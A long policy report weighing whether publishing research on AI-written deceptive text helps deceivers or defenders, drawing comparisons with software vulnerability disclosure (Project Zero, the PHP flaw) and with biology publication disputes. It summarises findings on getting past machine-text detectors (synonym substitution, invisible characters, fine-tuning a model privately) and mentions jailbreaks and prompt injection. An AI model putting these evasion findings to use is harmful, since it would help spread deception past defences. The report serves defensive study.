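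Even an investigator who has a deceiver's prompts may not be able to tell where they came from. A propagandist who asks for a cynical article about NATO could have copied the request from a paper or an online forum, or made it up. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI-search services were using their posts by putting invented names, phrases and figures in the posts and looking for them in the answers. Authors who publish a prompt could likewise include an unusual but harmless phrase, and AI companies could search for it in the accounts they ban. Careful deceivers would delete the phrase, so the search could identify only careless ones.

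The trade in AI-search visibility is perhaps the closest thing to a traced case of publication helping people deceive. Vendors call their service "generative engine optimization", a term Liu and colleagues credit to a research paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. The shared term doesn't show that the vendor who posted false research for $14 learned anything from the paper. Marketers had been trying to influence ordinary search engines for years and may have borrowed only the name.

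A fair comparison is also hard to find. If a technique becomes more common after a paper describes it, the cause could be the paper or the better models that came out in the same months. Wack and colleagues knew the day DC Weekly changed its method, but nobody knows whether or when a deceiver reads a paper. The effect could also take years to appear. DC Weekly's operators, for example, started using GPT-3 about three years after OpenAI first offered it. Comparing papers that include their prompts with papers that omit them would be misleading too, because authors are more likely to withhold prompts they consider dangerous.

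### What the lack of traced cases means

On an optimistic reading, people who want to deceive rarely need research papers. OpenAI could see what its banned users typed, and it describes mostly translation, short comments and routine office work. Many of the operations also struggled to find an audience, and better text would not have given them one. This evidence does not depend on the absence of a case traced to a paper.

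On a pessimistic reading, the people who gain most from papers are the ones nobody detects. Someone who can train a model to pick persuasive replies, or build a phishing program from a published description, can probably also run models privately. Threat reports are not a random sample. Anthropic's researchers said their 2025 examples were "selected because they clearly illustrate emerging trends", according to Security Boulevard. The reports mostly describe what the operators did and contain little about where they learned to do it.

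The absence of traced cases is weaker evidence if investigators would not recognise a published method when they saw one. Suppose that one in five operations used such a method. The chance of finding no traced case among ten operations would be 14% if investigators recognised the method nine times in ten, and 82% if they recognised it one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the lower recognition rate seems closer to the truth, because nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that its investigators compare prompts with the research literature.

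The optimistic reading is still more plausible for propaganda, because what we know about operators' prompts and audiences supports it. The case is weaker for phishing, because tailoring increases clicks, a working program is harder to write than a prompt, and criminals have an obvious financial reason to automate. The Cambodian scammers had already connected a chatbot to their advertisements, so fraudsters like them can build such tools without help. A published program would matter more to fraudsters who can't, but nobody knows how many there are.

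## Does publication help people who defend against deception?

Researchers can measure how much a publication helps defenders more easily than how much it helps deceivers, because they can build a defence with and without the published material and compare the two. The Grover team made the first well-known such comparison in 2019 and used the result to argue for releasing their generator.

### Do defenders need the generator?

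Grover's detector was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best alternative, but it was also much larger, with 1.5 billion parameters when the alternatives had at most 355 million. When Zellers and colleagues tested a Grover detector with 355 million parameters on the same articles, it was 79.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of that size. At equal size, then, the detector closely related to the generator was about nine percentage points more accurate.

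A second experiment supports publication more strongly. A defender usually has only a few articles from a new fake-news site, so Zellers and colleagues gave the detector between 16 and 256 articles from the largest version of Grover and filled the rest of the training set with articles from the next smaller version. Accuracy was about 78%, compared with about 50%, or chance, without the smaller version's articles. A published generator can therefore help defenders detect text from a stronger private one, at least if the two are closely related.

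Defenders may need only a generator's text, however, not its weights. Solaiman and colleagues reached their 95% accuracy on GPT-2's text by training RoBERTa, a model built for reading text rather than writing it, on samples of GPT-2's output. But accuracy could drop sharply when GPT-2 wrote with different settings from those used for the training samples. Having the weights would let defenders generate samples at every setting, whereas a fixed set of samples may not include the setting a deceiver uses.

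Publishing the detector can also help forgers, who can discard the articles it flags. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that releasing their detector could help people evade it.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested what happens when a deceiver customises a model and keeps it private. They had GPT-4o and three other models write tweets taking a stance on 11 divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 real tweets, which took at most three hours and $26. The best detector recognised ordinary GPT-4o's tweets with 99.9% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 71.6% for the fine-tuned version, even after training on that exact model's tweets.

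Defenders would not have labeled tweets from a real propagandist's model, so Dawkins and colleagues also trained detectors on text from related models. For one small fine-tuned Llama model, detectors were 86.4% accurate when trained on its own tweets, 78.2% when trained on tweets from a sister model and 56.1% when trained on tweets from the ordinary Llama. They conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact generator.

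That conclusion seems too strong for this example, because the sister model's tweets closed about three-quarters of the gap between the ordinary Llama and the ideal case. But both models were trained on the same collection of tweets, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attacker would not have.

Weak signals become more useful when defenders judge whole accounts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two freely downloadable models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They gave the models a profile of each user and sometimes examples of that person's replies in similar discussions. They then trained detectors on the imitations and tested the detectors on real AI-run Twitter accounts.

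Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a machine-written message above a human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On single messages, the best new detector scored 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the best existing one. Averaging the scores of each account's messages raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.86. The test was fairly easy, since the bots predated the latest models and their own messages had revealed them to be bots.

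This is good evidence that generating realistic deceptive text can help defenders, but weaker evidence that they need a new generator, because both models were already public. Trokhymovych and colleagues added a way of using them, and released the code along with a trained detector. They kept the messages private to protect the users. A bot operator could use the same code to imitate people, although the team points out that it relies on well-known techniques.

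### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

A detector that wrongly flags a lot of human writing is of little use, no matter how much machine-written text it catches. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore set nine detectors to flag 1% of ordinary human text and then changed the texts.

| Detector | Text | Machine-written text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
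| Binoculars | Unaltered | 74% | About 1% |
| Binoculars | About a fifth of the words replaced by synonyms | 30% | Under 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Full length | 72% | About 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Cut to 50 words | 32% | About 1% |
| RADAR | Full length | 24% | About 1% |
| RADAR | Cut to 50 words | 74% | 61% |

Even the best of these results would mean many false alarms on a large platform. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, Binoculars would catch 74 of them but also flag about 99 articles written by people.

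Paraphrasing by another program reduced detection less than synonyms did, lowering Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 68%, though software designed to evade detectors is much more effective. It is also easy to make detectors flag human text. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into it, one detector flagged every human document in one of their two collections. Removing the characters fixed the problem, but similar cleaning could not undo the synonyms.

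Detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a test of 13 detectors in which the share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Detectors can work on short texts if they were trained on the same kind of writing. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), detectors for scientific writing came close to their best performance at about 125 characters. But defenders rarely know so exactly what kind of writing they will face. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a survey of machine-written text on Reddit, left out everything under 250 tokens (roughly 180 words) to avoid false alarms. That cutoff is sensible, but it would exclude most of the short posts and comments that influence operations produce.

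Newer and larger generators make detection harder. In tests by Trokhymovych and colleagues, Binoculars scored 0.73 on the smaller of two models and 0.61 on the larger, while their own best detector fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Training on fresh examples clearly helps, but none of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and many of Shill and Nandi's texts came from models as old as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

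### Machine-written text and false text

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not detect deception. It would flag an honest email written with a chatbot's help and miss a lie typed by hand. Before September 2023, it would have found little on DC Weekly, because the site's operators were still copying articles from other sites.

Zellers and colleagues recognised that Grover's detector relies on patterns in the wording and does not check evidence. Dawkins and colleagues point to astroturfing, in which a few people fake the appearance of widespread support. Every opinion in such a campaign may be one that somebody sincerely holds, but the campaign misleads readers about how many people hold it. Knowing that a machine wrote the posts is a useful clue, but defenders also need to know whether the accounts are working together.

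Checking facts is a separate and difficult task. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two models write 92 news stories containing errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. GPT-4o rejected 36 of its own 47 stories, five of them for the wrong reason, and accepted nine. When the team split the stories into 1,337 claims, GPT-4 left fewer undecided with search results than without them, but made more mistakes. Newer models would probably do better, but a report of something that supposedly happened this morning may have no reliable source to check it against.

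### Learning from real disinformation

Some defences need no generated text. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) present MALINT, a dataset of 1,600 articles from about 50 news sources. Annotators working with professional fact-checkers judged 584 of the articles to be disinformation and labelled their apparent aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views.

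The team then tested whether considering a text's possible aims helps a language model recognise disinformation. They first had the model explain whether each of five aims was present. They then gave it back its own analysis, with a warning that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked for a verdict. They scored the verdicts with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses disinformation or flags credible text. Across five models and five English datasets, the average F1 rose from 0.716 with ordinary prompts to 0.778, a 9% improvement. In six other languages, the average improvement was 20%.

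These models had no training on MALINT, so a defender could use the method with only the prompts and the descriptions of the five aims. The annotated articles mattered more for the separate task of naming all of an article's aims at once. Small models trained on these articles reached an F1 of up to 0.82, while the best large model without that training reached 0.57. Releasing the dataset seems to do more good than harm, because the annotations took experts a lot of work and a propagandist gains little from articles that were already online.

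### Making models write less propaganda

A developer can also try to train a model not to write deceptive text. Jose and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 to avoid propaganda, then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new topics.

| Training | What the model learned from | Articles classed as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 24.1 |
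| Supervised fine-tuning | Neutral articles only | 14% | 5.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of neutral and propagandistic articles, with the neutral one preferred | 28% | 5.3 |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation | The same pairs, combining both approaches in one process | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people checked 50 articles from the best version of the model. One classed 49 as free of propaganda and the other all 50, so the model had not merely learned to evade the detector. The tests covered only requests for propaganda, so they do not show whether the model could still write a competent campaign speech.

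Training on neutral articles alone produced most of the improvement, lowering the share to 14%. Adding the propagandistic versions lowered it by at most four more percentage points, and a developer who wants that gain can generate the propaganda with its own model. The published method and result are therefore more useful to developers than the dataset. None of the three stops a propagandist who downloads the original Llama.

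### Training and warning people

Solaiman and colleagues thought readers' reactions to GPT-2's news stories showed a need for public education. Some readers noticed mistakes or missing sources but still rated a story as credible because it sounded plausible.

Teaching people to recognise machine-written text is unlikely to solve this. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, people identified the source of a tweet correctly 61% of the time when the machine-written tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 54% when they came from the fine-tuned version. One clue was that ordinary GPT-4o used far more emojis than people do, but after fine-tuning the difference was negligible. It makes more sense to teach habits that work whoever wrote the message, such as phoning a colleague before acting on an unusual request. Staff trainers may want a few realistic phishing emails for practice, but they don't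 need a program that can produce thousands.

A warning needs only the finding. The danger is that it may also make people more sceptical of true stories.

This side effect matters because most of what people read is not fake. Suppose somebody sees 95 true posts and 5 false ones, and believes 80% of the true posts and 60% of the false. If a warning lowers these figures to 75% and 50%, the reader believes, on average, 0.5 fewer false posts but nearly 5 fewer true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if believing a false post would have cost the reader their savings. Specific warnings should reduce trust in true posts less, because "check any request to change bank details" gives people no reason to distrust the news.

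Researchers also hope to warn institutions, but it is hard to find a platform or government that changed something because of a paper on deceptive text. In the clearest response so far, six AI-search services promised to consider the findings of Liu and colleagues, but this followed a private report. GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories far more often than GPT-4o, but there is no evidence that published research was the reason.

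The lack of traced cases is slightly stronger evidence for defenders than for deceivers, because deceivers have good reason to hide where they got a method, while a company that fixes a problem can usually credit the researchers who found it. But companies keep some defences secret, and many of these papers are less than a year old.

### Which benefits depend on the artefacts?

| Defensive use | What has to be public | Could defenders make it themselves? |
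|---|---|---|
| Warning people and setting priorities | The finding | No, unless they repeat the study |
| Recognising disinformation by its aims | The method and prompts | Yes, with some expertise |
| Training a model to avoid propaganda | The method | Yes, including the training articles |
| Detecting text from a widely available model | Nothing beyond access to the model | Yes |
| Detecting text from a private, fine-tuned model | Text from that model, or from a close relative | Only a substitute, which is cheap to make but less effective |
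| Comparing detectors fairly | A shared set of labelled texts | Not separately, because everyone needs the same set |

Even where defenders could in principle generate the text themselves, small teams and fact-checkers without programmers may benefit from getting it ready-made.

Generated datasets become outdated quickly. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect that defenders will have to keep retraining their detectors on text from the latest models. Code that works with any model stays useful for longer than a fixed collection of texts, both to defenders and to deceivers.

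## How does computer security handle publication, and does its practice carry over?

Researchers who publish on deceptive text often borrow terms from computer security, a field with long experience of publishing findings that attackers could use. Shevlane and Dafoe note that OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Many security researchers now prefer the term "coordinated disclosure", because "responsible" implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible.

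### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and usually sets a deadline. The vendor writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and delivers it to users. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applies a strict 90-day deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether the vendor released a patch early, on the last day or not at all.

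| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | After 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw against real users | After 7 days |
| Somebody else has published the details | Immediately |
| The vendor asks for earlier publication | Earlier |
| Publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent | Later, which has happened five times in 12 years |

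The public can follow the process in outline. Project Zero posts a notice on its *Reporting Transparency* page within about a week of reporting a flaw. The page lists, for example, flaws the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline that expires on 28 January 2027. Willis (2025) explains that the notices are partly meant to speed up the later stages of a repair. A patch often goes first to other companies that build the component into their own products, and users remain exposed until those companies pass it on.

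Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and up to 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team dropped the extra time because a patch shows attackers which code was wrong, and language models now help them exploit the flaw almost immediately. The models also make several people more likely to find the same flaw, so a private report protects users for less time than it used to.

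Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they could not yet fix. Vendors also feared that they would repair the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or that some of them would give up on meeting the deadline.

### Full disclosure and secrecy

The deadline is a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of secrecy thought researchers should tell only the vendor and wait for a fix, however long it took, because a public description shows attackers where to look. Supporters of full disclosure published everything at once, often with exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw to break in). They complained that vendors ignored private reports, and argued that customers could not protect themselves from flaws they didn't know about. The mailing list Bugtraq, founded in 1993, became a well-known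 place for full disclosure.

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a head start and keeps the threat of publicity. Both require a vendor, because a head start is useless unless somebody writes a fix in that time, and publicity pressures only people who could have prevented the problem.

Full disclosure could both increase attacks and speed up repairs, and people disagree partly about which effect is larger. The finding that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure is good evidence for the first effect, but it doesn't show how much sooner vendors repaired the flaws.

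When researchers work with vendors, attacks on any particular published flaw seem to be rare. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracks 442 flaws that the public catalogue credits Anthropic with finding. As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had exploited two of them. This is mildly reassuring about publishing flaws, but less so about publishing exploit code, which catalogue entries do not normally contain. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and many of the flaws may be in software that few attackers care about.

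### More flaws than people can fix

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. VulnCheck puts Anthropic's 442 at roughly 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026, which implies a total of between 80,000 and 100,000 by early November.

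People still have to check the findings and repair the software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the ledger's figures for 2 November.

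| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. That is too harsh, because nobody can fix a flaw they have not heard about. About 4% of the 5,087 disclosed flaws were marked as fixed, which is a fairer measure. Even this may be too low, because *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger omits repairs Anthropic's partners make to their own products. Confirmed patches had risen to 629 by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but about seven in eight of the disclosed flaws still had no confirmed patch.

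Some of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic said in October that its people had been able to review only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws found by then. When it passes more of this work to the projects, they have to sort good reports from bad. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Anthropic still plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. Unless repairs speed up, shorter deadlines will make more flaws public before anyone has fixed them.

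### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 a coordinated disclosure about PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, broke down in public. In 2024 one of PHP's developers had noticed that it could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. At the time nobody could show how an attacker would use this to take over a server, and every proposed fix risked breaking something else. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure".

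On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif had a working exploit. The PHP team made the fix its top priority and released it 71 days later. A private demonstration was therefore enough to get a neglected flaw fixed. The two same-day reports also support Silvanovich's view that people who find a flaw can no longer assume they are the only ones who have found it.

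PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the fix had to go through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat. The PHP team and its partners also contacted large cloud hosts and worked with companies such as Cloudflare that could block attacks on websites that had not yet updated. This preparation protected users but required telling many more people about the vulnerabilities before they were public.

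Two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, along with screenshots of an anonymous post. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and that copies circulated after the firm deleted it. PHP moved the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but could not release the fix immediately because the packaging was unfinished.

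Chainguard, one of the companies that had received the patch in advance, then published its own fixed version more than six hours early. This helped its customers, but it also let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up. Amazon did record an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but that attempt may not have succeeded.

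Advice based on the leak was also poor. Daubois (2026), a member of the PHP security team, writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated tip, to switch off a particular setting, helped only against a second, related flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the officially preferred temporary protection against the main flaw. Half-public information can thus alert attackers while leading defenders to the wrong fix.

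Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attack activity began soon after the patches came out. Still, by 30 October Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of website break-ins. But of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive updates, and Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the October patches had only partly repaired.

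### Trust has no vendor

Despite its difficulties, PHP had a small group of people who could write a fix and a way to send it to millions of computers. Deceptive text exploits people's trust, which nobody can fix by sending out an update. Shevlane and Dafoe's mention of trust in a familiar voice refers to a real fraud in which criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Software might detect the fake voice, but it would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag an honest caller.

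Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, criticised OpenAI for waiting several months when delays for software flaws often last about one. A month can be enough for software because the vendor uses it to write and test a patch. In 2019 nobody was preparing an equivalent fix for readers of fake news, so the comparison could not show that one month was better than nine. A delay before publishing deceptive-text research needs its own reason, such as a detector that somebody is building.

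A 2003 case about door locks is perhaps a better comparison than software. In many large buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key. Matt Blaze, a researcher with a background in computer security, published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key, so anyone with a key to one office could potentially open the whole building. Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

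The locksmiths' complaint was reasonable, because somebody would have had to replace the locks by hand, building by building, and most owners probably never read the paper. Blaze's argument is that owners can't weigh a risk they don't know about. An owner who did read the paper could put a separate lock on the most important room without replacing the whole system.

That defence of publishing is weaker for much deceptive-text research. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning people about a weakness is most valuable when it is one of many hidden ones, and redundant when everyone can already see the danger. Few building owners could have guessed that an office key could be used to work out the master key. Most people already know that an email may be a lie, so a paper is useful as a warning only if it adds something more specific, such as that a message mentioning a real coworker and project may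 still be fake.

Security researchers also sometimes allow more time before disclosing flaws that are hard to repair. Project Zero has made exceptions to its disclosure deadline for flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which are in processors and so are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary programs. But a longer deadline only helps if some protection will be ready by the end of it.

### What somebody can fix

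The contrast between software and trust is easy to exaggerate. Half of the vulnerable PHP systems may stay vulnerable, while some deceptive techniques depend on a service that one company controls. Authors can usefully ask whether anyone could act on an early warning.

| Finding | Who could act | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes propaganda on request | Its developer | Train it to refuse or write neutrally | Older copies that people have downloaded |
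| Invented articles appear in AI-search answers | The search service | Trust certain websites less | Websites that the service still trusts |
| A phishing email gets past a filter | The mail provider | Change the filter | New wording that gets past it again |
| Generated reviews look real to shoppers | The shopping site | Check purchases and look for linked accounts | Reviews from accounts that look genuine |
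| Staff believe an email that mentions their work | Each employer | Require a phone call before a payment | Employers that never hear of it |
| A private, fine-tuned model writes like a real person | Nobody in particular | Look for coordinated accounts | Most of the problem |

For the first four, coordinated disclosure carries over fairly well. Liu and colleagues used it when they reported their posting strategies to ten AI-search services. Silvanovich mentions that software vendors sometimes respond to a flaw by temporarily disabling part of a program. A search service could similarly stop citing a website while it works on a better fix. Mail providers could receive sample phishing emails before a paper appears, just as Cloudflare could prepare its defences before the PHP release.

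Another argument from computer security is that attackers often find flaws without help. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this for software, where flaws are in constant supply and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Much the same is true of prompts, since a fraudster can try dozens in an afternoon. The argument is weaker for a method that took a large experiment to develop, such as training a model on measured changes in people's opinions.

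Defenders may also discover the method on their own. If only a platform can fix the problem and it already knows about it, publication has to be justified by its value to somebody else.

### Disclosure to nobody

An author who claims to have followed responsible disclosure should be able to say who received the report, when, and how they responded. Shen and colleagues appealed to responsible disclosure but mentioned no such report. Releasing their dataset may still have been right, but the term suggests that somebody had a chance to prepare. When there is nobody to notify, authors would be clearer if they said so and defended publication on other grounds.

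Authors who want to notify an AI company may find that it has no suitable place for the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. They found that 36% of the companies had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Companies that provide models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI-specific problems. Among policies that addressed a type of problem, acceptance varied widely.

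| Type of problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, or smuggling instructions into what a model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks, or prompts that get round a model's safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| False statements the model makes up | 1 | 6 |

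Companies mostly accept reports of problems that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Most findings about deceptive text would count as harmful output or jailbreaks, which more policies exclude than accept. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense when a user gets a rude answer, but a phishing email written in that session can also harm the person who receives it. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". This repeats the patchability argument, although OpenAI could at least train its next model differently.

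Many of these programmes pay for reports, and some companies that exclude an AI problem from payment still accept reports of it through another channel. Google has a separate programme for abuse, and Anthropic's policy invites reports on the safety of its models. The rules also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025.

Even a proper report to a company may achieve little. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several companies how invisible characters could mislead their language-processing systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not introduce a fix at the time. Authors can still report a problem to the company affected and record its answer in the ethics statement. If the company says it does not intend to fix the problem, the authors know that waiting for a fix will not protect anybody, and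 can decide what to publish on that basis.

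## How does biology handle publication, and does its practice carry over?

Like researchers who study deceptive text, biologists often have no vendor to notify, and a new vaccine can take years to develop and longer to reach everyone. Biology may therefore be a better guide than software to publishing about a weakness that nobody can quickly repair, although the harm people fear from biological research is very different.

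### The main publication disputes

| Research | What the authors withheld | For how long | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox virus made deadlier by accident (2001) | Nothing | – | No known misuse; the pest control it was meant for never arrived |
| The 1918 influenza virus, rebuilt (2005) | Nothing | – | No known misuse; a modern vaccine protected mice against it |
| Bird flu that spreads through the air between ferrets (2011–2012) | Nothing in the end, though a government board first asked for cuts | Delays of about four and six months | No known misuse; health agencies look for the mutations, with disputed benefit |
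| An apparently new botulinum toxin (2013) | The gene sequence | A little over a year | An existing antitoxin turned out to work |

The mousepox researchers, in Canberra, were trying to make mice infertile. They added a gene for an immune signalling molecule to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and even some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the same change could make smallpox resistant to the vaccine. The paper was already public by the time most people heard about the danger. Concern about it helped lead the American government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board can recommend that authors change or withhold a paper, but cannot order them to.

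The board's first big case was the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Researchers led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rebuilt it to find out why it was so deadly. The board supported full publication. Late in the process, the researchers added a statement that the work was meant to protect public health, and some critics found the timing suspicious. The justification has held up fairly well, though. In 2010, other researchers reported that the vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice against the 1918 virus, which makes the published sequence less dangerous than it seemed.

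The bird flu case was harder, and the board changed its mind. The H5N1 virus rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, found mutations that let versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 the board unanimously asked both teams to publish their conclusions without the methods or the mutations. It wanted only people who needed the full details, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains, to get them.

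No system existed for doing that. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified and under which country's laws, and then trust all of them to keep the secret. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly for this reason. In March the board read revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

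The board also became involved very late. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011, and journals had sent both manuscripts to reviewers. By then the only choices were to publish or to try to retract information that many people partly knew.

The botulinum case is the only one of the four in which researchers withheld data. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin in a baby with botulism. Because existing antitoxins did not seem to stop it, the researchers published without the gene sequence, which they planned to release once there was a treatment. A sequence was public by the end of 2014, and in 2015 other researchers reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that a standard antitoxin neutralised it. Withholding the sequence until there was a treatment was sensible, but it made it harder for outsiders to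 check whether the toxin was as dangerous as the researchers thought, and may have prolonged a false alarm.

The lack of known misuse in all four cases is only mild evidence that publishing was safe. Very few people try to make biological weapons, and fewer could have used these papers. Even if each paper had carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster, the four together would most likely have caused none.

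### How the United States controls risky experiments

The American government rarely tries to stop scientists from publishing unclassified research. It has more control over which experiments it pays for.

Biology at first relied on lists. A 2012 policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and a project needed special review only if it combined an item from each list. The government added institutional committees in 2014 and a framework for reviewing the riskiest projects before funding in 2017, then merged the rules in 2024. A list is easy to apply but misses anything not on it, such as mousepox in the 2012 policy.

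In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful) until a new policy was in place. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026 and replaced all earlier rules. It drops the list of agents and relies on a judgement about risk. It bars federal funding for work likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that only might have such an outcome can still receive funding after a review.

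Researchers must assess their own proposals and write down their conclusions. If a project might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps weigh its risks and benefits and plan safeguards. A single national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. This body can also check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say the rules don't apply to them. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

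The policy offers mostly advice on publication. Journals should consider reviewing such papers more strictly than others, and a project's safeguards can include warning a journal before submitting. The aim is to settle the difficult questions before the project produces results that might need to be withheld.

Much of this system was not yet running in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH, the main American funder of medical research, has its own rules. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue such rules, until 17 November, while another gives them 180. Just before the earlier deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for guidance.

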